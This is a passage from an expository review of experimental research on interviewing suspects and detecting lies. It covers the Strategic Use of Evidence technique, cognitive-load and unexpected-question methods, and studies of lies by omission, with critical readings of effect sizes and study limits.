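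Of eight facts about the last phase, the suspects admitted an average of 3.63 after confrontation, 2.63 after early disclosure and 2.03 when the interviewer withheld the evidence. The confronted suspects admitted significantly more than the other two groups combined. The comparison with early disclosure alone is less convincing. The published averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.46, which could be due to chance with 30 people per group (p is about 0.08).

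The average for the confronted suspects also combines two different patterns. Twelve admitted more than half of the facts about the last phase, while the others mostly held back. Ten withheld information throughout the interview. Tekin and colleagues suggest that some of these suspects thought withholding was still the best way to look innocent. Others may have decided that the interviewer had already made up her mind, since she had not let them explain anything.

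Most of the suspects who heard the evidence early moved the other way, from open to withholding. Twenty-five of the 30 started openly, meaning that they contradicted none of the evidence they had just heard. Of these, 22 later began withholding information, most of them when the interviewer reached the phase she had no evidence about. They had matched their accounts to what she knew, as the theory predicts.

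The confronted suspects may have given up because they could not explain themselves, but results conflict on whether letting suspects explain helps. *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* describes a follow-up experiment in which Tekin and her colleagues asked some suspects to explain their inconsistencies and gave others no opportunity to explain. Only the suspects given no opportunity revealed more than an early-disclosure group. A small number of those asked to explain refused, and they revealed less afterwards.

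Lennart May, Granhag and Tekin found the opposite in an experiment with 88 volunteers. In the non-judgemental version of their interview, the interviewer began by telling the suspect that if he was innocent, it was her duty to show it. When he contradicted the evidence, she described it neutrally and paused for a few seconds so that he could comment. These suspects revealed 5.59 of 11 new facts on average, against 4.20 after confrontation and 3.79 after early disclosure. Only the non-judgemental interview did significantly better than early disclosure, but it did not differ significantly from confrontation, the other SUE version.

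A pause may work better than a request to explain because it lets a guilty suspect decide whether to respond. But the groups in both May's and Tekin's experiments were small enough that chance could have affected the results, and nobody has shown that using a pause instead of a request caused the difference. In May's experiment, suspects who explained at least one inconsistency about the second phase, or had none to explain, went on to reveal an average of 5.94 new facts, compared with 3.44 for the others. This fits the idea that a suspect has to keep engaging with the interviewer, although people who were inclined to talk anyway would show the same pattern.

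Luke and Granhag tested the shift-of-strategy approach in a larger experiment with 300 volunteers. They registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance. They used three different espionage plots and varied the order of the phases, so that the details of a single plot could not explain the result. A comparison group answered the same questions without hearing any evidence.

Interviewers who immediately challenged every inconsistency obtained more new information than the comparison group (d = 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.75). The gain was small, at 0.59 of a point on a scale from 0 to 5, but only 26% of their suspects revealed nothing about the last phase, compared with 43% of the comparison group. Interviewers who challenged only serious inconsistencies did not obtain significantly more new information than the comparison group (d = 0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.09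 to 0.46).

The table compares these experiments. The effect sizes for the experiments by Tekin and May were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Volunteers | Comparison | Effect on new information |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Tekin and colleagues | 90 | Confrontation against early disclosure | d about 0.46, not significant |
| May, Granhag and Tekin | 88 | Confrontation against early disclosure | d about 0.16, not significant |
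| May, Granhag and Tekin | 88 | Non-judgemental interview against early disclosure | d about 0.66, significant |
| Luke and Granhag | 300 | Challenging every inconsistency against showing no evidence | d = 0.47, significant |
| Luke and Granhag | 300 | Challenging only serious inconsistencies against showing no evidence | d = 0.18, not significant |
| Polman and colleagues | 101 | Late against early disclosure | No effect found |

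The null result from Polman and colleagues is compatible with the positive ones. In the shift-of-strategy approach, the suspect discovers partway through the interview that the interviewer knew more than she had revealed, and he can still change his strategy. A suspect who hears the evidence only at the end has little chance to do so. Withholding evidence may therefore be enough to expose a lie, but an interviewer who wants new information probably has to reveal some of her evidence while she still has questions to ask.

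### Whether suspects really shift

It is less clear that the approach works for the reason its developers give. Luke and Granhag expected suspects in the comparison group to reveal little throughout, and suspects in the shift-of-strategy interviews to become more open during the interview. Instead, suspects in all three groups tended to reveal least about the last phase. A statistical model that let the pattern across the three phases differ between groups did not fit the data significantly better than one that gave all groups the same pattern. Immediate challenges made suspects reveal more overall, but the experiment did not show suspects becoming more open from one phase to the next.

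The suspects' own reports support the theory better. Of the suspects the interviewer challenged immediately, a third said they had changed strategy during the interview, compared with 26% of those she challenged only on serious matters and 12% of the comparison group. Many explained that the interviewer knew more than they had thought.

According to the theory, the suspect first overestimates what the interviewer knows about the last phase and then decides to talk about it. May, Granhag and Tekin tested this by playing each suspect the recording of his own interview, stopping after each phase so he could tick the facts he had believed the interviewer knew at that point. Just before the interviewer asked about the last phase, suspects in the two SUE groups thought she knew an average of 1.58 of the 11 facts she did not know, compared with 0.72 in the early-disclosure group. This difference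 was not significant. By the end of the interview, the averages were 3.85 and 1.90, a significant difference.

Most of the overestimation therefore appeared after the interviewer began asking about the last phase. Her questions may have caused it, or suspects may have concluded that she already knew what they had just told her. Across the whole experiment, suspects who overestimated her knowledge more also revealed slightly more (a correlation of 0.26), but the correlation was not significant within any one type of interview. In May's experiment, the interviewer's manner may have mattered as much as the suspect's guess about her evidence.

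Pleasantness cannot fully explain why suspects reveal more, though. In Luke and Granhag's experiment, suspects whom the interviewer challenged immediately revealed more than the comparison group, even though they enjoyed the interview less and thought they had performed worse. Luke and Granhag suggest that the technique may work because it lets suspects notice that withholding is damaging their credibility. If so, an interviewer has to make suspects uneasy about their stories without making them think that she has stopped listening.

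### Suspects who know the technique

None of the volunteers in the experiments described so far had been told how the interviewer planned to use her evidence. Real suspects may know, since they can learn this from police manuals, lawyers and the internet. Tekin and colleagues refer to two experiments, both led by Luke, in which the researchers gave suspects such knowledge beforehand. In one, they warned the suspects that there might be evidence against them. In the other, they explained SUE, including that the interviewer would try to produce inconsistencies before revealing her evidence.

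Guilty suspects with this knowledge tended to become more forthcoming, presumably to avoid contradicting evidence they could not see. After the warning about possible evidence, about half of the suspects became open and half withheld information. Innocent suspects were open, and their statements were consistent with the evidence, whatever the interviewer did.

This makes the technique weaker for an interviewer trying to detect lies. In the illustrative wallet case, a contradiction raised the chance of concealment from 20% to 60%. Suppose that half of the thieves who would have denied touching the wallet have read about SUE and now admit touching it, but give an innocent reason. The share of people concealing something who contradict the fingerprints then falls from 60% to 30%, and a contradiction raises the chance of concealment to only 43%. The absence of a contradiction also becomes weaker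 evidence that someone is concealing nothing.

The same knowledge may help an interviewer who wants new information. A thief who knows how SUE works still does not know whether the police have his fingerprints, a recording from the shop or a witness at the bin. To be sure of not contradicting any of this evidence, he has to account for all three, and he may reveal that he was somewhere nobody saw him. Knowing the technique protects him fully only if he also knows what evidence the police have, or if he stops answering.

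Experienced suspects may well stop offering information. Tekin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people whom the police had interviewed before were unwilling to offer it, because they saw it as the interrogator's job to prove their guilt. A volunteer who has agreed to convince an interviewer of his innocence is unlikely to react that way.

### Limits of the experiments

The volunteers had little at stake. In Tekin's experiment they could win five cinema tickets, and in Luke and Granhag's they could enter a lottery for 500 Swedish kronor, about $47. Tekin and colleagues argue that real suspects are more motivated to avoid contradicting the evidence, so confrontation might work even better on them. But a suspect who might go to prison also has a stronger reason than a volunteer to keep quiet about where he went, so higher stakes could either strengthen the effect or reverse it.

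The researchers also decided who was guilty and told the volunteers to persuade the interviewer of their innocence. This made nearly all of them suspects who were willing to talk but denied guilt, the kind SUE is designed for. The results provide little evidence about how many real suspects are like that, or about people who chose to commit a crime and have practice in lying about it.

All the experiments in the table on new information used only guilty suspects. Tekin and colleagues justify this by pointing to an earlier experiment in which 59 of 60 innocent volunteers revealed everything about the phase for which the interviewer lacked evidence, whichever technique she used. Those volunteers had no obvious reason to hold anything back. Luke and Granhag recommend testing innocent people who do have something to hide.

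In Luke and Granhag's experiment, the interviewer spoke as if she had a volunteer's fingerprints from a certain object, although nobody had collected fingerprints or camera recordings. The design guaranteed that this evidence was true, because a volunteer could not have stolen the documents without touching the object. With false evidence, an interviewer who challenges every inconsistency could press an honest suspect to change a true account.

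Hartwig, Granhag or Luke co-wrote the paper on every experiment described here except the one by Polman and colleagues. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an American government body based at the FBI, funded both the training study with American officers and the experiment with 300 volunteers. These ties do not show that the results are wrong, and Luke and Granhag published their failed predictions along with the successful one. But people who develop a technique also tend to write the best script for it and choose the method they compare it with, so tests by other teams are especially valuable. Polman and colleagues confirmed that late disclosure makes guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often, but they did not confirm that it makes them reveal more.

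## Experiments with mental load and unexpected questions

If the police had found no fingerprints on the wallet, the officer could not use SUE and would have to judge the man's account by its quality alone. In the mid-2000s Aldert Vrij, Ronald Fisher and others began developing the cognitive approach, a set of techniques for interviews like this. One technique is to impose cognitive load, extra mental work meant to burden liars more than truth tellers. Another is to ask unexpected questions, which a truth teller can answer from memory and a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. The approach also includes ways to encourage people to say more.

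### Why extra work should cost a liar more

Suppose the man from the shop lies to the officer, saying that he spent the afternoon at home watching a film with his sister. Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2007), in *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*, give six reasons why this should take more effort than telling the truth. He has to make up the story. He has to keep the visit to the shop out of his answers. He cannot assume that the officer will believe him, so he controls his manner and also watches her for signs of doubt. He has to keep reminding himself to play his part. He also has to call up the false story deliberately, whereas a true memory usually comes to mind automatically.

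According to Vrij and colleagues, lying is likely to be harder than telling the truth only if the suspect cares about being believed and can easily recall the truth. An honest man trying to remember an ordinary afternoon from months ago may have to think harder than a thief with a simple story. Still, some evidence from real police interviews supports the idea that lying takes more thought. Suspects paused more and blinked less when they lied, and officers who watched the recordings thought the liars were thinking harder.

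If a liar is already using much of his mental capacity, extra work may leave him too little to lie well. The interviewer can ask him to tell his story in reverse, which runs against the order in which people store events and makes it harder to fill gaps from a general idea of how such events usually go. The interviewer can also give him a second task, such as remembering a car's licence plate while he talks.

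Other researchers doubted from the start that the extra work would fall mainly on liars. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) describes two of their objections. Honest people need mental capacity to remember things, so a second task may make them hesitate, and the interviewer may mistake this for lying. A second task might even help liars by taking their minds off the questions. Mental arithmetic, for example, is an established way to beat a polygraph test.

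The reasoning is also weaker for a lie of omission. If the man describes his real visit to the shop and leaves out only the wallet, he has almost nothing to invent. He still has to suppress one memory and watch the officer's reactions, but that is only part of the work a complete fabrication requires.

### Telling the story backwards

Vrij and colleagues tested the effect of asking people to recount events in reverse order on 80 students at a British university. Forty truth tellers played Connect 4, a game in which players drop counters into a grid, against someone working for the researchers. One person came in to wipe the board, and another came looking for a wallet and then claimed £10 was missing from it. The 40 liars never played the game. They took the £10, read a description of the game and the interruptions, and had to claim they had been playing.

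A uniformed police officer who did not know who was lying asked each student to describe everything that had happened. Half of the students had to start at the end and work backwards. The researchers told the students that they would receive £10 if they convinced the officer and would have to write a statement if they did not, but everyone received the money.

Trained coders measured 16 features of the students' speech and movement. When students recounted events in ordinary order, liars and truth-tellers differed on only one feature, with liars moving their hands and fingers less. In reverse order, they differed on eight, though two of those differences appeared only on a lenient statistical test. The table gives the averages for four of the 16 features.

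| Feature | Truth tellers, ordinary order | Liars, ordinary order | Truth tellers, reverse order | Liars, reverse order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Details of place and time | 17.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| Details of things heard | 6.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Words per minute | 163 | 169 | 164 | 142 |
| Leg and foot movements per minute | 15.0 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 13.8 |

Details of place and time fit the theory well. Liars who told the story backwards gave about five fewer of these details than liars who told it in order, while truth tellers gave slightly more when they told it backwards. But truth tellers who worked backwards also reported more of what they had heard. Police in several countries already use reverse order to help cooperative witnesses remember more, so some of the difference may come from better recall among truth tellers.

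Liars moved their legs less than truth tellers when recounting events in ordinary order, but more when recounting them in reverse, so an interviewer who learned this sign from one kind of interview would misread it in the other. Under the theory, reverse order should change the gap between liars and truth tellers. The change was significant for only four of the 16 features, and just missed significance for details of place and time (p = 0.057).

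The researchers then showed recordings to 55 police officers. Thirty-one watched 12 students tell the story backwards, and 24 watched 12 other students tell it in order. The first group judged 58% of the students correctly, compared with 46% for the second group. Reverse order mostly helped officers identify lies (60% accuracy compared with 42%). The difference for truths (56% compared with 50%) was not significant.

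Vrij and colleagues report that the 56% for truths was also well above chance, with a t-value (the distance from chance in standard errors) of 14.14. This seems to be a mistake, because comparing 56% with the 50% expected from guessing gives a t-value of about 1.5 from the published figures, which is not significant. Comparing 56% with zero gives a value as large as the one reported.

Much of the 12-point improvement also comes from a low starting point. The officers who watched ordinary interviews scored well below Bond and DePaulo's average of 54%, and those who watched the backward ones scored only slightly above it. Because the two groups of officers watched different students, a few unusually transparent liars in the backward interviews could have produced part of the gap.

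### Questions a liar has not prepared for

A suspect who expects an interview can rehearse answers only to the questions he anticipates. Suppose he says he was watching a film with his sister. They may have agreed beforehand on the film and what time it started, but probably not on who sat nearer the door or who got up first. If they really watched it together, they may remember these details. Interviewers therefore often ask about the positions of people and objects, or about the order and length of events.

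In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers* (2013), Lancaster and colleagues had 40 truth tellers carry out five tasks in a room. Another 40 people watched the room through a window and then claimed to have done five tasks there. The interviewer asked questions in pairs on the same theme. The first was easy to expect, and the second required the person to look at the event from a different point in time or space. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, which summarises the result, reports that liars gave fewer visual and spatial details when they moved from an expected question to an unexpected one. These liars had seen the room, so knowing what a place looks like did not fully protect them.

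Asking the man to draw the scene is unexpected in another way. He can say that he and his sister "sat in the living room" without deciding where anyone sat, but to draw it he has to place them somewhere. *Drawing-based deception detection techniques*, a review of such methods, adds that a real memory often includes the layout of a place, while a liar may have rehearsed only what to say. A truth teller should therefore find it easier to switch between describing a scene and drawing it.

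Interviewers can ask for the same information twice, once in words and once as a drawing. In a 2011 experiment, Leins and colleagues found that liars contradicted themselves more than truth tellers when one account was spoken and the other drawn. This could be because liars find drawing hard, or because they find it hard to switch formats. A follow-up experiment, *Drawing on Liars Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (2012), set out to separate these explanations, and its title suggests the second.

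Drawings can also show what a suspect has left out. Lancaster University describes an experiment in which Vrij, Leal and colleagues sent 31 police and military personnel to collect a package from another agent and deliver it elsewhere, then asked them to draw the place where they had collected it. About half had to lie, and most of these drew a different place they remembered visiting, which makes the experiment closer to a test of partial truths than most in this area. The liars usually left out the agent, and this omission alone identified 87% of them, though that is only 13 or 14 people.

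### Questioning two people separately

When two people give the same alibi, an interviewer can question them separately and compare their answers. The interviewer then holds one person's answers as evidence to test the other's. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested this with pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some of the pairs were lying.

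The interviewer questioned each person alone. She began with expected requests, such as describing what they had done in the restaurant. Then she asked about space and time, for example where the two had sat in relation to the front door and how long they had waited for their food. She also asked each person to draw the restaurant's layout. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod's later account, participants rated the questions about space and time as less expected than the general ones. Lying pairs matched each other less well than honest pairs, but only on these unexpected questions. Liars gave less detail throughout, and the difference was larger on the unexpected questions.

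According to the study's abstract, quoted in the blog post *What’s a good trick for outsmarting liars?* (2011), up to 80% of liars and truth tellers could be classified correctly by how well their answers to the unexpected questions matched, with drawings working best. The 80% figure is the best of several results, and it comes from comparing coded answers rather than from an interviewer's judgment while listening.

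*The Unexpected Questions Technique*, a guide for practitioners from the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), also links interviewing liars separately with contradictions between their accounts. But two honest people may also remember the wait for their food differently, and matching answers do not prove honesty. If the man and his sister describe a film they really watched together the week before, even their unprepared answers will agree.

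### A less favourable test

Most researchers in this area count details or contradictions in transcripts after the interview, but an officer at a security checkpoint has to decide immediately. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) therefore asked interviewers to judge each person right after questioning them.

Sixty students at the University of Sussex crossed the campus to collect coloured box files from another building. Another 60 read the same instructions and studied the same map, then falsely claimed to have done the task. Ten doctoral students, who had practised the interview script, each questioned 12 people without knowing who was lying. They asked everyone the same five ordinary questions. For the next five, a third of the students got more ordinary questions, a third got questions about how they had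 planned the task, and a third got questions about space and time, such as where the boxes had stood in relation to the door.

In a second experiment, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five answers. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements by the interviewers and by these readers.

| Last five questions | Interviewers: truth tellers | Interviewers: liars | Interviewers: all | Readers: truth tellers | Readers: liars | Readers: all |
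|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 75% | 20% | 48% | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% | 67% | 70% | 68% |

Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that their results give the technique little support. None of the interviewers' overall scores was significantly above chance. But each score comes from only 40 interviews, so the interviewers' true accuracy with questions about space and time could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%. The experiment was too small to show that such questions don't help.

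The readers did clearly better than chance with the same questions, but their 68% accuracy is based on only ten truthful and ten deceptive transcripts and may not hold for other speakers. Not seeing the students may have helped them. Interviewers often cited gaze, movement or nervousness as reasons for their judgements. Those who relied more on what the student had said tended to be more accurate, although this accounted for only 5% of the variation in accuracy.

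A more serious problem is that, by the students' own ratings, unexpected questions made the interview harder for liars and truth tellers by almost exactly the same amount. Vrij had argued that such questions make it harder only for liars, because truth tellers can rely on memory. Liars did find the interview harder than truth tellers did, with average ratings of 4.47 and 2.32 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

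An equal increase in load could still harm liars' answers more, because liars are already under strain according to the earlier reasoning about reverse order. But in a computer analysis that counted words about sights and sounds, place and time, emotions, and thinking, unexpected questions did not clearly widen the difference between liars and truth tellers in any category.

Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The questions about space and time included a request to retell the task in reverse order, so they combined unexpected questions with imposed load. Students also rated even the ordinary questions at 4.11 on a scale where 7 meant "completely unexpected", compared with 5.36 for the others. If liars had been surer that the ordinary questions were coming, they might have answered them better, which would have made the contrast larger.

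### The dispute over the size of the effect

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, pooled the research on imposing mental load, asking unexpected questions and encouraging people to say more. In 14 studies, researchers directly compared one of these techniques with an ordinary interview. Accuracy was 71% with the techniques and 56% without them.

The cognitive approach raised accuracy from 57% to 67% for truths and from 47% to 67% for lies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, therefore rose from 52% to 67%. These averages differ from the reported totals, probably because some studies gave only an overall figure, but the gain is 15 percentage points by either calculation.

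In 2018 Timothy Levine, J. Pete Blair and Christopher Carpenter objected that the total combined two kinds of results. In some studies, people watched or read an interview and decided whether the speaker was lying. In others, researchers coded features of the answers and used a statistical formula to sort liars from truth-tellers. Parkhouse and Ormerod report that Levine and colleagues separated the two and found 78% accuracy for the formulas and 62% for human judges.

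This matters because researchers typically build the formula knowing which speakers lied, an advantage no interviewer has. They choose the combination of features that best separates the liars from the other speakers, so the formula's accuracy will look too high unless they then test it on new speakers. The 78% indicates how much useful information the answers may contain, while the 62% is closer to the accuracy a police officer could expect.

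Vrij, Blank and Fisher replied the same year that a reanalysis supported their main results. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Levine and colleagues' figures showed that 71% accuracy was too high an estimate for human judges, but those judges might still do better with the cognitive approach than without it.

Erik Mac Giolla and Timothy Luke examined that question in a 2021 meta-analysis limited to human observers. In their 2022 review, Vrij and colleagues report that across 23 studies, observers were right 60% of the time when the interviewer had used a cognitive technique and 48% when she had not. The gain was still 12 points, but accuracy with the technique was much lower than 71%. As in the reverse-order experiment, observers of ordinary interviews did worse than the usual 54%, and the gain is only six points when measured against that figure.

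### Whether load widens the gap in reaction times

Reaction-time experiments test the theory more directly by measuring how much longer people take to lie than to tell the truth. If extra load hurts liars more than truth-tellers, it should widen this gap. Verschuere and colleagues combined 21 such studies with 792 participants.

The participants lied and told the truth by pressing buttons. In one kind of test, a man named Twan sees a series of names and has to press "no" when his own appears, as if he did not recognise it. In another, he answers questions such as whether his name is Twan, and a cue signals when to lie. A third kind measures how quickly he can pair statements about himself with the words "true" and "false".

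Researchers imposed mental load in 12 of the studies by giving participants an additional task, such as remembering a string of letters. Other participants had to answer in a foreign language or under time pressure, or take the test after losing sleep, experiencing stress or doing a tiring task.

| Condition | Average time to tell the truth | Average time to lie | Difference | Effect size d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
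| No added load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms | 1.45 |
| Added load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms | 1.28 |

Lying took longer in both conditions, which supports the idea that it requires more effort. But load narrowed the gap, because it slowed truthful answers and left lies almost unchanged. The pooled effect was small (g = −0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.02). Here g is a version of d corrected for small samples, and a negative value means a narrower gap. Of the 21 studies, load significantly widened the gap in two, significantly narrowed it in eight and had no significant effect in 11.

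Verschuere and colleagues speculate that too much load may remove a truth teller's advantage of having the answer ready, just as heavy traffic keeps a fast car from outpacing a slow one. Results varied so much between studies that the average may hide real differences. Answering in a foreign language narrowed the gap most (g = −0.56), but only three studies tested it. An additional task, the closest equivalent to remembering a licence plate, had an average effect of −0.13, which could be due to chance.

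The average effect was close to zero (−0.02) in the ten published studies and −0.34 in the 11 unpublished ones, so published studies alone would have given a different result. Low quality does not seem to explain the difference, since a prominent journal accepted three of the unpublished studies while the meta-analysis was being completed. The meta-analysis suggests that researchers may have been less willing to submit, or journals less willing to accept, results that contradicted the popular theory.

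These tests differ from police interviews because participants lied on instruction and did not have to keep a long story consistent. Button presses also cannot show whether mental load makes liars give fewer details, as it did in the reverse-order experiment. But someone who only has to hold back a true answer is in much the same position as the man who denies touching the wallet. The evidence gives little reason to expect a second task to help expose such lies.

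Verschuere and colleagues suggest that mental load might still help if interviewers watch how well a suspect performs the second task, since a liar may do worse at it even if his answers sound normal.

### Where the approach still helps

The evidence is better for asking useful questions than for making the interview as hard as possible. An interviewer also needs to know what to listen for. Vrij and colleagues report that, in the 2021 meta-analysis, observers who knew which verbal signs to look for were 76% accurate, while those who did not were 52% accurate. The two groups came from studies that may have differed in other ways, so knowledge may not explain the whole 24-point gap. But 52% is close to chance, which suggests that an unexpected question helps little if the interviewer judges the answer by the suspect's manner.

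Asking for a story in reverse order may also be useful without adding mental load. Vrij and colleagues describe a newer five-round interview in which the suspect tells the story freely, retells it after hearing an example of a very detailed account, tells it backwards, tells it while sketching, and finally adds sources that the investigator can check. Truth tellers added more specific new details than liars over the later rounds. The interview gives honest people several chances to remember, so it doesn't depend on overloading liars. The result cannot show how much the backward account contributed.

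The same review reports a pooled effect of d = 0.42 for the cognitive approach, from 25 studies, and of d = 1.06 for SUE, from eight. Vrij and colleagues treat this as a sign that lie detection may be easier when the interviewer has evidence. But the 0.42 is the improvement over an ordinary interview, while the 1.06 is the whole difference between liars and truth tellers in how well their statements fit the evidence, so comparing them is little help in judging which method adds more. Vrij and colleagues also point out that researchers often ask people about ordinary trips or memorable events, which may contain too few complications for the cognitive approach to work at its best.

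Independent evidence is also limited. Most research on the cognitive approach comes from Vrij's laboratory, and the less favourable results described here came from other teams. The techniques could have worked as well as reported in the original experiments but work less well elsewhere.

When a suspect tells partial truths, what a question is about matters more than how surprising it is. A man who took a wallet in a shop really was there, so he can draw the shop, say where the magazines were and describe his visit backwards without inventing anything. Two accomplices who planned a burglary over lunch really did eat together, so they will agree about the table and the food. An unexpected question can expose these suspects only if it concerns what they are hiding, such as who else came to the table or what the man was doing in the minute before he paid.

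## Experiments on suspects who omit rather than invent

Researchers have tested most questioning techniques on people who made something up. A suspect who only leaves something out, such as a man who describes his visit to a shop but doesn't mention the wallet, says nothing false. An officer who holds no other evidence has only that account to go on. Since 2020, researchers, mostly in Aldert Vrij and Sharon Leal's group at the University of Portsmouth, have run a few experiments to look for signs that something is missing from such accounts.

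### Omission, invention and mental load

*Omission Lies* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2025) describes several advantages of lying by leaving something out. If the omission is discovered, the liar can say he forgot, an excuse that would not work for a made-up story. He can also tell himself that everything he said was true.

Omitting information takes little invention, so techniques that add mental load should work less well against it. Adams-Quackenbush (2015) compared omission with falsification in a master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Load and Lying Types on Deception Cues*. She showed 100 volunteers a silent video of a driver fleeing after a collision, then told half of them to falsify details when questioned and the other half to leave details out. An interviewer asked seven questions, and during three of them the volunteers also had to remember a seven-digit number. Coders who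 did not know the volunteers' instructions counted nine possible signs of lying, such as blinks, pauses and hand gestures.

Falsifiers showed more signs overall than omitters (d = 0.64). Remembering the number made no significant difference to the total (p = 0.319), and it did not affect falsifiers more than omitters (p = 0.92). The thesis abstract reports a main effect of load, but this is a mistake, as the results and discussion both report none.

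Even the difference between falsifiers and omitters is hard to interpret. It came mainly from two of the nine signs, longer answers (d = 0.67) and more hand gestures (d = 0.89). People who have to leave things out will give shorter answers, and people who talk for longer have more time to gesture. The test of load was also weak. None of the volunteers could recite all three numbers, so many may have stopped trying to remember them. Adams-Quackenbush also had no truth-telling group, so her experiment can't show whether omitters behave differently from honest people.

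### Signs in a true account

The Portsmouth experiments included truth tellers. The researchers excluded what truth tellers said about the matter the other group hid, and compared the two groups on the parts that both could describe truthfully. They counted details and also complications, which are events that made things harder for the speaker, such as finding a museum closed on arrival. In later experiments they also counted common knowledge details, such as "he walked through the park", which anyone could give about that kind of event.

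*Verbal cues to deceit when lying through omitting information* (Leal et al., 2020) describes the first of these experiments. Leal and colleagues interviewed 44 truth tellers and 41 liars about a debriefing they had taken part in earlier, and the liars had to leave out one aspect of it. The two groups gave about the same number of details. Truth tellers reported more complications, but only when they told the story a second time. On average, people mentioned fewer than two complications in the whole interview, which is far too few to judge an individual by.

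In a follow-up experiment, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2023) showed 151 people a hidden-camera recording of three people planning to make a bomb. About half of the viewers had to lie by describing the meeting as if one of the three, an undercover agent called John, had not been there. In their first account, truth tellers reported 7.2 complications on average and liars 4.8 (d = 0.68), with no significant difference in the number of details. This time the groups' second accounts did not differ significantly in complications (p = 0.06), and liars, who could talk freely about everything except John, added more new details than truth tellers (12.6 compared with 9.8).

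The conversation made no sense without John's lines, so some liars attributed them to another person at the meeting. Their accounts therefore contained a little invention as well as omission.

In a 2025 experiment, 152 volunteers followed a man who collected a package from someone in a shopping centre and handed it to someone else in a park. Truth tellers described everything. One group of liars left out the meeting in the park, and another left out both meetings. When describing the rest of the walk, truth tellers reported an average of 10.0 complications, compared with 4.5 for those hiding one meeting (d = 0.96) and 5.1 for those hiding both (d = 0.85). The groups did not differ significantly in how much they reported seeing and hearing, or in how many details of place and time they gave.

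Vrij and Leal had expected people with more to hide to compensate by saying more about everything else, which would make large omissions harder to detect. The size of the omission made no such difference, so they tried again with a larger omission and 145 new volunteers. *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2026) reports that size again had no effect. In their summary, they single out only the finding that liars gave more common knowledge details. They do not mention complications as a sign of lying there, although these had been the most consistent sign until then.

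The same paper lists the effect sizes from the five earlier experiments, including a second from 2023 and one from 2024, both also led by Leal. In the table, a positive d means truth tellers gave more of what was measured, and a negative d means liars did. "Near the gap" refers to events just before and after the omitted part.

| Experiment | Details | Complications | Common knowledge details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
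| 2020, first account | 0.04 | 0.34 | not measured |
| 2023, hidden camera, first account | 0.21 | 0.68 | not measured |
| 2023, second experiment, first account | 0.65 | 0.81 | not measured |
| 2024, away from the gap | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 2024, near the gap | 1.51 | 0.43 | −1.04 |
| 2025, away from the gap | 0.37 | 0.99 | −0.45 |
| 2025, near the gap | 0.09 | 0.72 | −1.18 |

The first two rows give all details together, and the others give details of things seen or heard. Truth tellers reported more complications in every row, but the number of details does not reliably distinguish them from liars. Vrij and Leal expect differences to be larger near the gap, where a liar has to be careful about what he says. The difference in common knowledge details was larger there in both experiments that measured them. The difference in complications was also larger near the gap in 2024, but in 2025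 it was larger away from the gap.

It is also unclear why people who could tell the truth about an event left out its complications. There is only limited support for the explanation that liars deliberately keep their stories simple. In the 2025 experiment, only the liars who hid both meetings reported doing this significantly more than truth tellers, and in the hidden-camera experiment, only three of 75 liars mentioned it. In the latter experiment, 18 of 76 truth tellers said they had tried to be detailed, compared with five liars. The difference in complications may therefore come from truth tellers trying to tell everything.

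The instructions may have encouraged that effort. In both experiments the researchers told truth tellers to recall everything and told liars that the interviewer could not be trusted. People tend to say less to someone they distrust, so an innocent suspect who distrusts the police might sound like these liars. In the hidden-camera experiment the liars were also protecting someone else, and Leal and her colleagues suggest testing whether people who hide their own wrongdoing give different accounts.

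Even if the difference is real, an officer could not rely on it to judge an individual suspect. In the 2025 experiment, truth tellers averaged 10.0 complications, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If their scores were normally distributed, about a fifth of them would fall below the average of the liars who hid one meeting.

### The model statement

An interviewer can try to get more information from a short account by playing a model statement, a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail. The recording shows how much detail the interviewer wants. Vrij, Leal and Fisher (2018) explain in *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* that this works better than a request to "tell me everything", perhaps because an example is easier to follow than an abstract instruction.

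The Portsmouth group uses a recorded 734-word account of a day at a motor race. The story is real because invented examples tend to sound thin, and the event is unusual so that a liar cannot borrow details from it. The interviewer asks the suspect for a free account, plays the recording, and then asks for the account again. She focuses on what the suspect adds the second time, because the length of a first account depends heavily on how talkative he is.

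The model statement makes people say more. In the hidden-camera experiment, the researchers played it to half of the participants. Those who heard it added an average of 17.3 new details in their second account, compared with 4.7 for the others (d = 1.60), and more complications (2.2 compared with 1.0). But it did not significantly widen the difference between truth tellers and liars. Similarly, Vrij and colleagues report that in eight of the first nine model statement studies, the technique drew about as much extra detail from liars as from truth tellers.

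Vrij and colleagues argue that interviewers should listen for the kind of detail a person adds. In two studies, truth tellers added more complications than liars after a model statement. In another, liars gave more peripheral details, which could change without altering the main story. The second finding may not apply to lies of omission. They suggest that liars turn to peripheral details because inventing the core of an event is difficult and risky, but a liar who was there can describe most of the core from memory.

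In *The impact of model statements on verbal differences between truth and lies* (2026), a model statement made truthful and deceptive statements easier to tell apart when participants wrote them, but a second experiment with spoken statements did not replicate this. The result is discouraging for police interviews, since suspects mostly speak.

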